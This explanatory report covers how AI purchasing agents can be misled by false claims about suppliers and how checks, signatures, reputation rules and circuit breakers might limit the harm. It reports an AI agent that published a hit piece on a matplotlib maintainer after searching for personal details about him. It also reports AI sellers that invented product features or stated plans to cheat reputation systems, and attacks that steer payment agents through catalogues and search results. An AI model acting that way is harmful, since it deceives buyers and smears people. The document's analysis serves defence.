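If two agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both err 0.25% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. With that correlation, both agents would err 1.4% of the time, nearly six times as often. If one customer's agent wrongly drops the valve maker, each of the other 39 customers' agents then has about a 29% chance of doing the same. The valve maker would lose about 11 of those 39 customers on average, compared with two if the errors were independent.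 This is only an illustration, because the correlation was measured on general true-or-false claims, not on supplier screening.

Pairing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors (0.26 instead of 0.36), but both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With a second way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates mattered more. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much independent information as two. A buyer adding a second model as a check should therefore choose an accurate one, even if it comes from the same company as the first.

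### Claims that agents write

Agents can also create the false claims that other agents later find. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned the proposal down because the project had reserved the task for human beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the agent had also searched the web for personal information to use against him.

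Outsiders cannot be sure that the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* points out that a person may have posed as an AI. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. In the log Shambaugh compiled, the post appears eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests software, although the operator could have sent instructions during them. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person wrote it.

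The post convinced some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. Then the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and included quotations from him that an AI tool had invented. The site took the article down the same afternoon, and Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted it two days later. An agent that searched for Shambaugh while the article was online could have found false statements in two places, one of them a respected news site. Shambaugh replied publicly to the post the same day, but a small supplier could do that only if it knew about the post. An agent working for a losing bidder could publish something similar about the winner.

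Yu and colleagues tested how far a planted claim spreads among agents. They put six agents in a network, five honest and one instructed to promote a falsehood, such as the existence of an invented product. Over ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and kept notes. An honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could then find. The ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims when asked about them outside the simulation. After ten rounds in it, the average share of honest agents that accepted a claim was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and between 85% and 95% for the four Qwen models.

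In a separate test with two small models, removing the dishonest agent halfway through changed acceptance of the false claim by less than one percentage point. Its articles were still online, and the other agents still had their notes. Acceptance also stayed high when the honest agents never published, so the claim didn't need their articles to spread. Corrections worked better than general warnings. In one model, a reminder to weigh the evidence reduced acceptance from 84% to 80%, while a correction sent to every agent reduced it to 28%.

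The experiment makes agents look more gullible than they would be with better information. The researchers invented the subjects of the claims and made sure the simulated web contained nothing else about them, so an agent that tried to check a claim would have found only sources that supported it. A real supplier has a company registration, past customers and perhaps a court docket that shows no lawsuit. A new supplier with little written about it is closer to the invented subjects in the experiment.

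How far a falsehood spreads also depends on who repeats it. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a network of agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, errors spread faster and further when they started with well-connected agents. Errors that started with agents at the edge of the network often didn't spread. By analogy, a false entry in a database that many buyers consult is likely to do more damage than the same claim on an obscure blog.

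### When a false claim of insolvency comes true

A false claim that the valve maker is about to run out of money can become true because buyers believe it. D'Errico and colleagues quote a line from 1928 by the sociologists W. I. and D. S. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Robert Merton later called such claims self-fulfilling prophecies. Most false claims stay false however many buyers believe them. For example, the valve maker's certificates would still be genuine even if every customer thought it had forged them.

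Suppose the valve maker has $600,000 in cash. One supplier delivers $10,000 of castings a day and others together deliver $5,000 of parts a day, all on 60 days' credit, so the firm owes them about $900,000 at any time. The firm is profitable and pays on time. Then a false claim that it has filed for bankruptcy appears in an AI summary.

| What the suppliers do | Extra cash needed | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
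| Nothing | $0 | $600,000 |
| The castings supplier cuts credit to 30 days | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| All suppliers cut credit to 30 days | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| All suppliers demand payment on delivery | $900,000 | A shortfall of $300,000 |

In the last row, the firm can't pay its bills, although nothing was wrong with it before the report. Insurers can speed this up. Many suppliers insure themselves against customers who don't pay, and one insurer may cover several of the firm's suppliers. If the insurer's software treats the report as true and withdraws the cover, those suppliers have a reason to cut the firm's credit on the same day. Customers who put their orders on hold make the cash shortage worse.

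Checking the claim may not stop this. Suppose the castings supplier's agent looks up the court records and finds no bankruptcy. It can safely keep giving credit if it expects the other suppliers to do so. But if it expects them to demand cash, it will also expect the valve maker to be unable to pay soon, and the castings supplier could lose up to $600,000 by waiting. The agent may then cut credit over a report it knows is false. A valve maker whose finances haven't changed can survive or fail depending on what each supplier expects the others to do.

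A bank that examined the valve maker's accounts would find a profitable firm with a temporary need for cash, and could prevent its failure by lending it the missing $300,000. But that takes time, and the bank's own screening software might have read the same summary. If the firm does fail, software that rates sources by their record would count the false report as a correct warning, as it would have counted the tariff headline.

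### Could agents stop a rumour?

People pass on rumours partly because checking is tedious. A purchasing manager who hears at a trade fair that the valve maker is in trouble may repeat it without looking anything up. An agent could search a court docket in seconds every time it came across such a claim.

Suppose that each buyer who believes a rumour tells three others. If half of the listeners believe it, each believer creates 1.5 new ones and the rumour grows. If the listeners are agents that check the record, and only 10% of them still end up believing it, each believer creates 0.3 new ones. The rumour then dies out with an average of about 1.4 believers, including the first. Agents can therefore stop a rumour without rejecting it every time, as long as each believer convinces fewer than one other on average.

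Some evidence suggests that models can be steadier than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models in a trading experiment that tends to produce bubbles and crashes when people take part. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value, and most of them forecast prices better than people did. Their final results were also more alike than people's. This similarity does no harm when they all stay close to the right value, but if they all misread the same report, none of them will trade against the mistake.

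The rumour calculation also assumes that each agent's check fails independently of the others. Forty agents that each look up the court docket, the company register or their own delivery records can catch one another's mistakes, especially if they share what they find. But if all 40 consult the same commercial database and its entry on the valve maker is wrong, every check will confirm the rumour.

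## What should an agent check before it acts on a claim?

When an agent reads an accusation against the valve maker, it can check whether the claim concerns this firm, whether a primary record supports it, when the event happened, how many people reported it independently, and what the firm says about it. It should make these checks in roughly that order, because the first ones take the least effort and the later ones depend on them. If the agent has the wrong firm, for example, even a careful docket search will return records about another company.

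| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the firm's registration number | A namesake's lawsuit | A false label on the right firm | Seconds |
| Find the primary record | Invented or exaggerated claims | Misconduct that nobody has taken to court | Minutes, sometimes a small fee |
| Check the date of the event | Old news, paid debts, renewed certificates | A recent falsehood | Seconds, once the record is open |
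| Trace reports to their origins | Copies that look like confirmation | One false report from a source with a good name | Minutes to an hour |
| Ask the firm | Errors that only the firm can explain | Lies by the firm | A day or more |

The costs are guesses for one claim about one supplier. An agent can often stop checking early. For example, if the right court has no record of a lawsuit, it hardly matters how many websites mention it.

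### From the name to the firm's answer

Every registered company has a number in an official register. Many also have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity worldwide. News stories rarely include either, so the agent usually has to find the court filing, which names the defendant in full. An agent that knew Wolf River Electric's legal name could have compared it with the parties in the attorney general's notice and found no match. If the agent can't establish which firm a report is about, it should record the identity as unknown, not as a match. A claim about a firm with a different number may still be relevant. Two subsidiaries of one group have different LEIs, but customers of one may have good reason to care about a fraud case against the other, especially if the same people run both.

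The primary record for a lawsuit is the docket of the court that would hear the case, and for a sanction it is the government's own list, not a data vendor's copy. An empty result means little if the agent looked in the wrong place. State attorneys general often sue in state courts, so an agent that searched only federal dockets could miss a real suit. If the agent finds a case, it has to check whether a court has ruled or someone has only made an allegation. Sergii Grybniak accuses Google and X of getting this wrong about him.

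An agent should check when the event happened, since the date on the page may be much later. United's bankruptcy filing was almost six years old when a newspaper's website displayed the news under that day's date. The agent should also check how the matter stands now.

An agent traces a report by looking for the writer's source, such as a link, a named person or an interview. It then groups the reports that share a source and counts each group once, because a copy adds no evidence. Publication times and shared mistakes help identify these groups. For example, two articles that misspell the chief executive's name in the same way probably have a common source. Tracing the 2025 tariff headline would have led from Reuters to CNBC and then to earlier posts on X, but no further. An agent should count these as one weak report, however respected the outlets. Tracing is most useful for claims that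 no official record can settle, such as a rumour that the valve maker's best engineers have left.

Asking the firm is the slowest check. A bare denial is weak evidence, since a guilty firm would probably deny the claim too, but the firm may be able to supply something the agent can verify, such as a receipt for a tax debt it has paid. The question has to name the specific claim, because an honest firm told only that the agent has "found adverse information" won't know what to respond to. The agent should take the firm's contact details from its own vendor records rather than from the source of the claim, since Vinci's forgers put a false phone number in their press release. Asking also warns a dishonest supplier, which could forge a document before it replies.

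### What a docket search adds

In the earlier screening example, one flag left the valve maker with a 15.4% probability of a serious problem, or odds of 18 to 99. Suppose the alleged problem is a lawsuit over forged test certificates, and the agent now searches the court docket. The search finds 95% of real suits and wrongly confirms a suit for 1% of firms that don't face one.

Search finds a suit: (18 ÷ 99) × (95 ÷ 1) = 17.3, a probability of 94.5%

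Search finds nothing: (18 ÷ 99) × (5 ÷ 99) = 0.0092, a probability of 0.9%

The docket search would confirm about 86 of the screen's 90 correct flags and about five of its 495 wrong ones. It would therefore clear about 490 wrongly flagged firms and miss four or five real suits.

This result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which holds only if the docket search doesn't repeat the screen's mistakes. If the screen flagged the valve maker because of a namesake, and the agent searches the docket by name alone, it will find the namesake's lawsuit and take it for confirmation. If that happened with 30% of the wrongly flagged firms, only 37% of confirmed suits would actually involve the flagged firm.

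### How sure should the buyer be?

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. If the buyer acts and the claim is true, the buyer avoids a loss L (after paying for the action itself). If it acts and the claim is false, it bears a cost C for nothing. Acting beats doing nothing when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The table applies this to the valve maker, with invented costs that are lower than those in the restaurant comparison.

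| Action | C | L | Justified above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an order | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9.1% |
| Terminate, counting only the buyer's cost | $20,000 | $300,000 | 6.25% |
| Terminate, adding the supplier's $180,000 loss | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |

Counting only its own costs, the buyer needs less evidence to end the account than to pause one order, because the valve maker bears 90% of the $200,000 total cost of a mistaken termination. At a 15.4% probability that the claim is true, an agent instructed to minimise its owner's losses would end the account. It would be following its instructions correctly, even though the valve maker is probably innocent.

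The 40% threshold counts the firm's full loss, even though another valve maker gets the business. If a competitor gains $150,000 of the $180,000, the net cost of a mistaken termination is only $50,000 and the threshold falls to 14.3%, just below the valve maker's 15.4%. The lower threshold makes sense if only total wealth matters, but most people would think the firm's loss should count even if a competitor gains.

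The conflict exists only while the probability is between 6.25% and 40%, and either result of the docket search moves it out of that range. If the search raises the probability to 94.5%, termination is justified even when the supplier's loss counts in full, and if it lowers the probability to 0.9%, termination isn't justified even for a buyer that counts only its own costs.

The selfish buyer also does better by searching first. Compared with doing nothing, it gains about $29,200 on average if it terminates at once, and about $43,700, minus the cost of the search, if it terminates only after the docket confirms the suit. The search is therefore worth over $14,000 to the buyer alone, provided nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If the search takes several days, the agent can place a hold until it finishes, since 15.4% is above the 9.1% threshold. If it takes ten minutes, the agent can search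 before it places the next order.

So a buyer that terminates on the first flag is mostly being careless and does itself some harm. The conflict is harder to avoid when no record exists or a check takes months. The formula also covers only one buyer at a time, and 40 separately justified holds on the same day could still ruin the valve maker, so buyers also need limits on simultaneous actions.

### Certificates and altered accounts

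A false claim in a supplier's favour usually comes from the supplier, so the agent should get its confirmation from someone else. For a certificate, the agent should check that the issuer's own database lists the certificate number for this firm and these products, with an expiry date that hasn't passed. Checking only that the number exists isn't enough, because a forger can copy a genuine number from another company's certificate. The agent also shouldn't follow a link printed on the certificate, since it may lead to a copy of the issuer's website like the one the Vinci forgers built.

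A contract dispute decided in August 2026 shows how such a check can work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had terminated its contract with Venergy, a construction management company. Venergy contested the termination and sought about $4.23 million for delays, while the VA sought about $1.84 million from Venergy. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that Venergy handed over audited financial statements that the VA's damages expert struggled to reconcile with information the department already had. The VA alleged that someone at Venergy had placed white boxes over parts of the statements for 2020, 2022 and 2023 to hide schedules of its contracts and earnings. Venergy called this inaccurate, then produced clean copies in February 2026.

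The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals found that the VA would have had to defend against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million if it hadn't detected the changes. The board dismissed the $4.23 million claim as a sanction.

The evidence that AI was involved is weak. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who was keen on the AI model Grok had access to his Adobe Acrobat account, but that he didn't know whether this person had altered anything. The company hadn't asked the former employee or held an internal investigation. Someone could also cover part of a page with a white box without using AI.

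The VA's expert noticed a conflict with other information, a method that works just as well against a fake that looks perfect. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Washington Technology's sister site that catching AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on fakes bad enough for a person to notice. That may be true for a reader who has only the document. Comparison fails if the buyer has nothing to compare the document with, so for a new supplier, an agent could ask the auditor for the accounts directly.

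Inside Government Contracts' *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (2026) draws two lessons from the decision that also apply to purchasing. Producing accurate documents later doesn't erase the misconduct, and one falsified document casts doubt on that party's other submissions. The board still kept its sanction narrow. It let Venergy keep contesting the termination and didn't dismiss the VA's claim, because the altered documents were unrelated to either. A procurement agent that finds one altered certificate should likewise recheck the supplier's other documents before treating them all as forgeries. It should also find out who altered the certificate, since a distributor may have done it.

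### What a signature proves

A digital signature makes some of these checks automatic. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If an auditor had signed Venergy's statements, adding the white boxes would have made the signature invalid.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI system, is developing signed credentials for companies. It offers a digital version of the LEI code called the verifiable LEI, or vLEI. GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)* describes how software can use it to confirm the identity, authority and role of a person who acts for a company. A vLEI could have helped Bloomberg with the fake Vinci release, but only if Vinci signed all its real releases, because otherwise a missing signature would not have been evidence of a fake.

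In *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), GLEIF argues that an AI agent needs to carry proof of the organisation it acts for, the authority it has, and the limits of that authority. It proposes new credentials for this purpose, called Agent Mandate Credentials. Companies may run many short-lived agents, so they would have to issue and cancel credentials constantly, and a system in which an outside body approves each one might be too slow. This is a working paper, and GLEIF has an interest in wider use of LEIs. GLEIF describes its example of an agent with such a credential as a prototype, so a valve buyer can't yet expect to meet many agents that carry one.

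Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with a narrower problem, which is how a seller can know that an agent has permission to buy. Its specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines signed permissions called mandates. If one of the valve maker's customers let an agent order without supervision, a purchase would go roughly like this:

1. A manager approves limits for the agent, say $21,000 for valves this month. The resulting "open" mandates contain these limits and the agent's public key.
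2. The agent puts together an order, and the valve maker returns a signed description of the goods and the price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the valve maker that the agent may buy these goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the valve maker's description, so nobody can reuse them for a different order.
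4. The valve maker and the payment companies check the signatures and limits with ordinary code, not a language model, and return signed receipts.

Mandates are records of what a user has authorised an agent to do, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. In a dispute, these records can prove what the manager approved and what each party saw.

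Signatures don't prove that the goods match the description. AP2 makes the seller responsible for its inventory and prices, but doesn't restrict what the signed description may contain. If the description promises valves tested to 40 bar, the signature proves that the valve maker promised this, but the valves may never have been tested. A signature on an accusation has the same limit. If World-Check had signed its entry on Finsbury Park Mosque, the entry would still have been wrong, though the signature would have identified who had to answer for it.

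A valid mandate may not reflect what the buyer wanted. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out that AP2 mainly protects the transaction after signing, and does not protect the catalogues, messages and search results that lead the agent to a choice. No complete public AP2 system existed to test, so they built their own and showed that attacks through these sources can work.

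AP2 also does little for a supplier that loses business over a false claim, because it creates a record only when an agent buys something. If the agent reads that the valve maker forged its certificates and orders from another supplier, the mandates name that other supplier, and the valve maker receives nothing.

### Qualities that no register records

No official record shows whether the valve maker delivers on time or whether its valves still seal after five years. An existing customer can look at its own deliveries, but a new one has to rely on what other buyers report. Reputation systems turn those reports into a score, and sellers can exploit them in several ways. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested five:

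- Reputation lag: a seller cheats now because the bad ratings will take time to appear.
- Initial window: a new seller cheats while nobody has rated it.
- Value imbalance: a seller earns good ratings on cheap orders and then cheats on an expensive one.
- Re-entry: a seller with a bad record starts again under a new name.
- Exit: a seller cheats just before it leaves the market, when ratings no longer matter to it.

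In a simulated market with only ratings to restrain them, AI sellers built on GPT-4o planned to cheat in several ways without being prompted to. When researchers questioned them before they acted, all of them said they intended to cheat on exit, 63% planned re-entry, 43% planned to exploit the initial window, 23% value imbalance and 16% reputation lag. These are stated plans, not actual fraud, but people do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose 44% before they left.

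A registration number helps against re-entry, although the owner of a bad firm can always register another one.

### A penalty that forgives some complaints

A marketplace usually can't tell whether a complaint is justified. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rule, called CARP, that uses only the complaint rate and the seller's current reputation:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

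Here r is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of its buyers who complain. The marketplace chooses c, the overall severity of the penalty. The tolerance for mistaken complaints is τ (tau), and λ (lambda) makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. In the paper's simulation, τ is about 0.075 and λ is about 3.6.

A seller with complaints from 5% of its buyers, the simulation's normal rate of mistaken complaints, loses nothing. A seller with complaints from 15% is 7.5 percentage points over the tolerance. It loses 0.075c if it has the lowest reputation and 4.6 times as much if it has the highest. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so each lie it tells produces fewer complaints. Without this adjustment, trusted sellers could lie with a smaller penalty than anyone else.

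Researchers simulated markets of 30 AI sellers with products from real catalogues. Under pressure to compete, the sellers invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when they were instructed to be honest. The AI buyers had no way to check the features. When shown an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, three of the four models chose the dishonest listing at least 95% of the time. The fourth chose it 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature and at least 90% of the time when it contained several.

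Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a flat penalty, 96% under three established reputation rules, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance. CARP also gave consumers and honest sellers the best combined result with all four models.

When the penalty only lowered their scores, the sellers went on inventing features about as often as before. They improved only when the researchers' software also gave them a note linking the drop to their last change. The comparison of the penalty rules used sellers that received these notes, and a real marketplace may not be able to make its sellers' agents read them.

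CARP also assumes that mistaken complaints are random and that nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which lets the marketplace estimate the normal rate of such complaints. The researchers leave colluding sellers to future work. The assumption of random mistakes is the weak point for a firm facing a false claim. If two of the valve maker's 40 customers complain by mistake in a normal year, the rate is 5% and the firm pays no penalty. If a false story leads four more to complain, as Google's summaries allegedly led people to complain about Wolf River, the rate reaches 15%. The valve maker then pays a penalty, which is highest if its reputation was excellent, because CARP treats those complaints as the few that buyers made despite trusting the firm.

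Chance can also push a small firm over the tolerance. If each of 40 customers has an independent 5% chance of complaining by mistake in a given year, four or more will complain, enough to exceed the tolerance, in about 14% of years. A seller with thousands of customers would almost never have this problem. A marketplace that used CARP for industrial suppliers would therefore need a wider tolerance for firms with few customers, even though that would let small firms cheat more before exceeding it.

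### Making sellers back their claims

A marketplace could let sellers stake money on their claims. Lei and colleagues tested this with ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers over ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns $6 instead of the $4 it would earn from a real one, and the buyer loses $4.

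In the version with warrants, a seller can back a claim of high quality with $8. After the purchase, the buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the buyer receives the $8 and the seller loses $2 on the sale. If the buyer challenges a false claim with probability q, lying earns the seller 6 − 8q dollars on average. That is less than the $4 earned by honesty when q is above 1/4, so buyers don't have to catch every lie. A challenge is worth its cost when the buyer thinks the claim has more than a 1/8 chance of being false, because a 1/8 chance of receiving $8 is worth $1 on average.

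Warrants reduced sales of misdescribed goods from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, although total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. There were only five runs of each version, and the results varied a good deal between runs.

The researchers also sent sellers messages about three kinds of financial pressure. Warrants nearly eliminated misdescribed goods when the messages were about platform fees or debt, but made little difference when they were about a price war (8.0 per run with warrants, 9.8 without). The marketplace set all the prices, so the sellers were reacting to the messages and not to a real fall in their margins.

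Other features of the simulation make the main result hard to generalize. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale over a bad rating. Ratings alone might have worked better in a market where buyers could refuse to buy. Warrants were also optional, so a seller could leave one off a false listing, sell the product anyway and keep the full $6. Lei and colleagues note that a rational seller would have done this. Part of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o's failure to exploit the loophole, and a stronger model might find it. Buyers could close the loophole by refusing claims of high quality that come without a warrant.

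In the simulation, buyers also learn a product's true quality as soon as they buy it, and every challenge costs $1 and gets the right answer. In practice, a valve may take years to fail, and the two sides may then argue about whether the buyer installed it properly. If a laboratory test costs $500 and the seller has staked $2,000, a challenge makes sense only when the buyer thinks the claim is at least 25% likely to be false. A larger stake would help, but it would tie up the seller's cash for as long as the valve might fail, which a large manufacturer can afford more easily than a new one.

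Both mechanisms are designed to catch sellers that falsely praise themselves. Warrants might also work against false accusations if the accuser put up the money. Someone who reported that the valve maker faced a lawsuit would lose the stake if the docket showed none, and checking a docket costs far less than testing a valve in a laboratory. Lei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could back their statements with a warrant shared more true information and less false information, but it didn't involve accusations against suppliers. A rival with a large budget might be willing to lose the stake to smear a supplier, while a former employee who really had seen forged certificates might not be able to afford it.

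## When should automated action against a firm be halted?

Even if every agent checks a claim carefully, 40 separately justified holds on one day could ruin the valve maker. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers to deal with a similar problem since 1988. These are preset rules that stop trading when a price or some other measurement passes a limit.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices suddenly fell by 5% to 6% and recovered almost as quickly. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of a joint report on the crash by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many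 of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

By 2:45:28 the futures had fallen 5.1%, and the exchange's software stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the individual trades and concluded that the high-speed firms had made the crash worse but had not caused it. They recommend more short pauses like this one, each followed by a coordinated reopening. But this was a single event, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

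Other pauses that afternoon did damage. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic stops, and the falling prices set these off at about the same time. Each firm had sensible reasons to stay out for a while. Its data might be wrong, for example, and some firms feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. But with so many gone, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The joint report concluded that one firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once.

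The five-second pause stopped both buyers and sellers, while the firms' own pauses left sellers without buyers. A procurement agent that holds an order likewise takes a customer away from the supplier. A circuit breaker that held every order to an accused supplier would therefore cause the harm it is meant to prevent. It should stop terminations, rejections and credit cuts, and let ordinary orders continue.

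### The exchanges' rules

American markets now have four main safeguards against runaway trading:

| Device | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one stock | For most large companies, 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for at least five minutes |
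| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | At 7% and 13%, all trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. At 20%, it stops for the day |
| Pre-trade risk limit | Limits that a broker sets on its own orders and its customers' | The broker's software blocks the order |
| Cancellation | A trade at a price far from the stock's recent value | The exchange cancels the trade |

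The market-wide halt is the oldest of these, and its history, recounted in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), shows how a fixed limit can go wrong. In 1988 the limits were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the limits, but when the halt was first triggered, in October 1997, the market had still fallen only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, and prices fell until they hit the second limit. The industry decided that neither fall had justified a halt. From 1998 the limits were percentages, starting at 10%. The market fell only 9% in the flash crash, so it did not reach the first limit. The present limits date from 2012.

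The SEC adopted the rule on pre-trade limits, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders, and orders above preset credit and capital limits, before they reach the market. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls.

Cancelling trades has been the most awkward measure. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level, so a trader whose price was 59% away got no relief. Firms also complained that they couldn't tell in advance which trades would stand. A firm that had bought and resold shares could find that the exchange had cancelled only one of the two trades.

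Exchanges now rely mainly on preventing bad trades. Under the rules in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), trades inside the price band nearly always stand. One exception applies when the band is based on a wrong starting price. Suppose a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, so each new share is worth $50, but the stock opens at $5 by mistake. The software then sets a band from $4.50 to $5.50, which blocks trades at the correct price and allows them at the wrong one. A limit on a procurement agent could fail in the same way if its baseline came from bad data.

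### Knight Capital

An exchange can see a firm's orders but not whether the firm meant to send them. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept count, so that it would stop once the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server went on sending orders after that point. It turned 212 customer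 orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes, and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

Knight had warnings and limits, but they weren't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it didn't affect the software that sent the orders. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even a crude comparison would have caught the fault, since 212 orders went in and millions came out.

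A company with a procurement agent needs the same kind of limit on what the agent sends out. Suppose a data provider mislabels a batch of firms, and the agent concludes that 495 honest suppliers are frauds, as many as the screen in the earlier example wrongly flagged. It could send out 495 terminations in a morning. Now suppose the company normally ends 50 supplier accounts a year, or one every five working days, and caps terminations at three a day. If terminations were independent, a fourth on the same day would happen by chance about once in 70 years. In practice they bunch together, for example after an annual review, but a fourth would still be a good reason to stop and check. By then the agent would have harmed three honest suppliers, but that is far fewer than 495.

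Ordinary code outside the agent should enforce the cap, since a model that has misread a claim could also misread an instruction to be careful. However, the cap does little to protect the valve maker, because all 40 customers could drop the company on the same day without any of their agents exceeding its cap.

### When halts make things worse

On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia, and the price bands set off more than 1,300 trading halts, according to ICI, a fund industry body. Over 80% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a paper by SEC economists, reports that 302 of 1,569 ETFs were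 halted at least once. Many funds must therefore have been halted more than once.

The rules themselves may have caused some of these repeated halts. According to FA Magazine, a study by the SEC's staff found that one exchange's narrow price bands limited how quickly funds could rebound after a halt, which may have led to further delays. ICI blames the lack of a common procedure for reopening. The fund managers ICI represents had an interest in blaming the exchanges that the SEC's staff did not share.

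The halts also came in clusters. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of ETFs that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to be halted as the quarter that followed it least closely. Halts in purchasing could cluster too. A false story about a steel alloy that every valve maker uses might set off halts for dozens of firms on one morning, and reviewers would have no time to examine each case.

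A second objection is that a halt can bring on the panic it should prevent. An investor who expects trading to stop soon has a reason to sell now, while she still can. Her sale lowers the price, which brings the halt closer and gives everyone else a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a model how it can arise and tests the model on trading data. The data cover S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market came closer to a limit, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Some of this would happen in any steep fall, even without a limit, so the data support the theory but don't prove it.

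In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt with a first limit of only 5%. The halt went off on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite for an older Chinese rule, which limits how far a single stock can move. Between 2000 and 2011, trading cooled as stocks approached these limits, possibly because a stock at its limit can still trade at that price, so investors are less afraid of being shut out.

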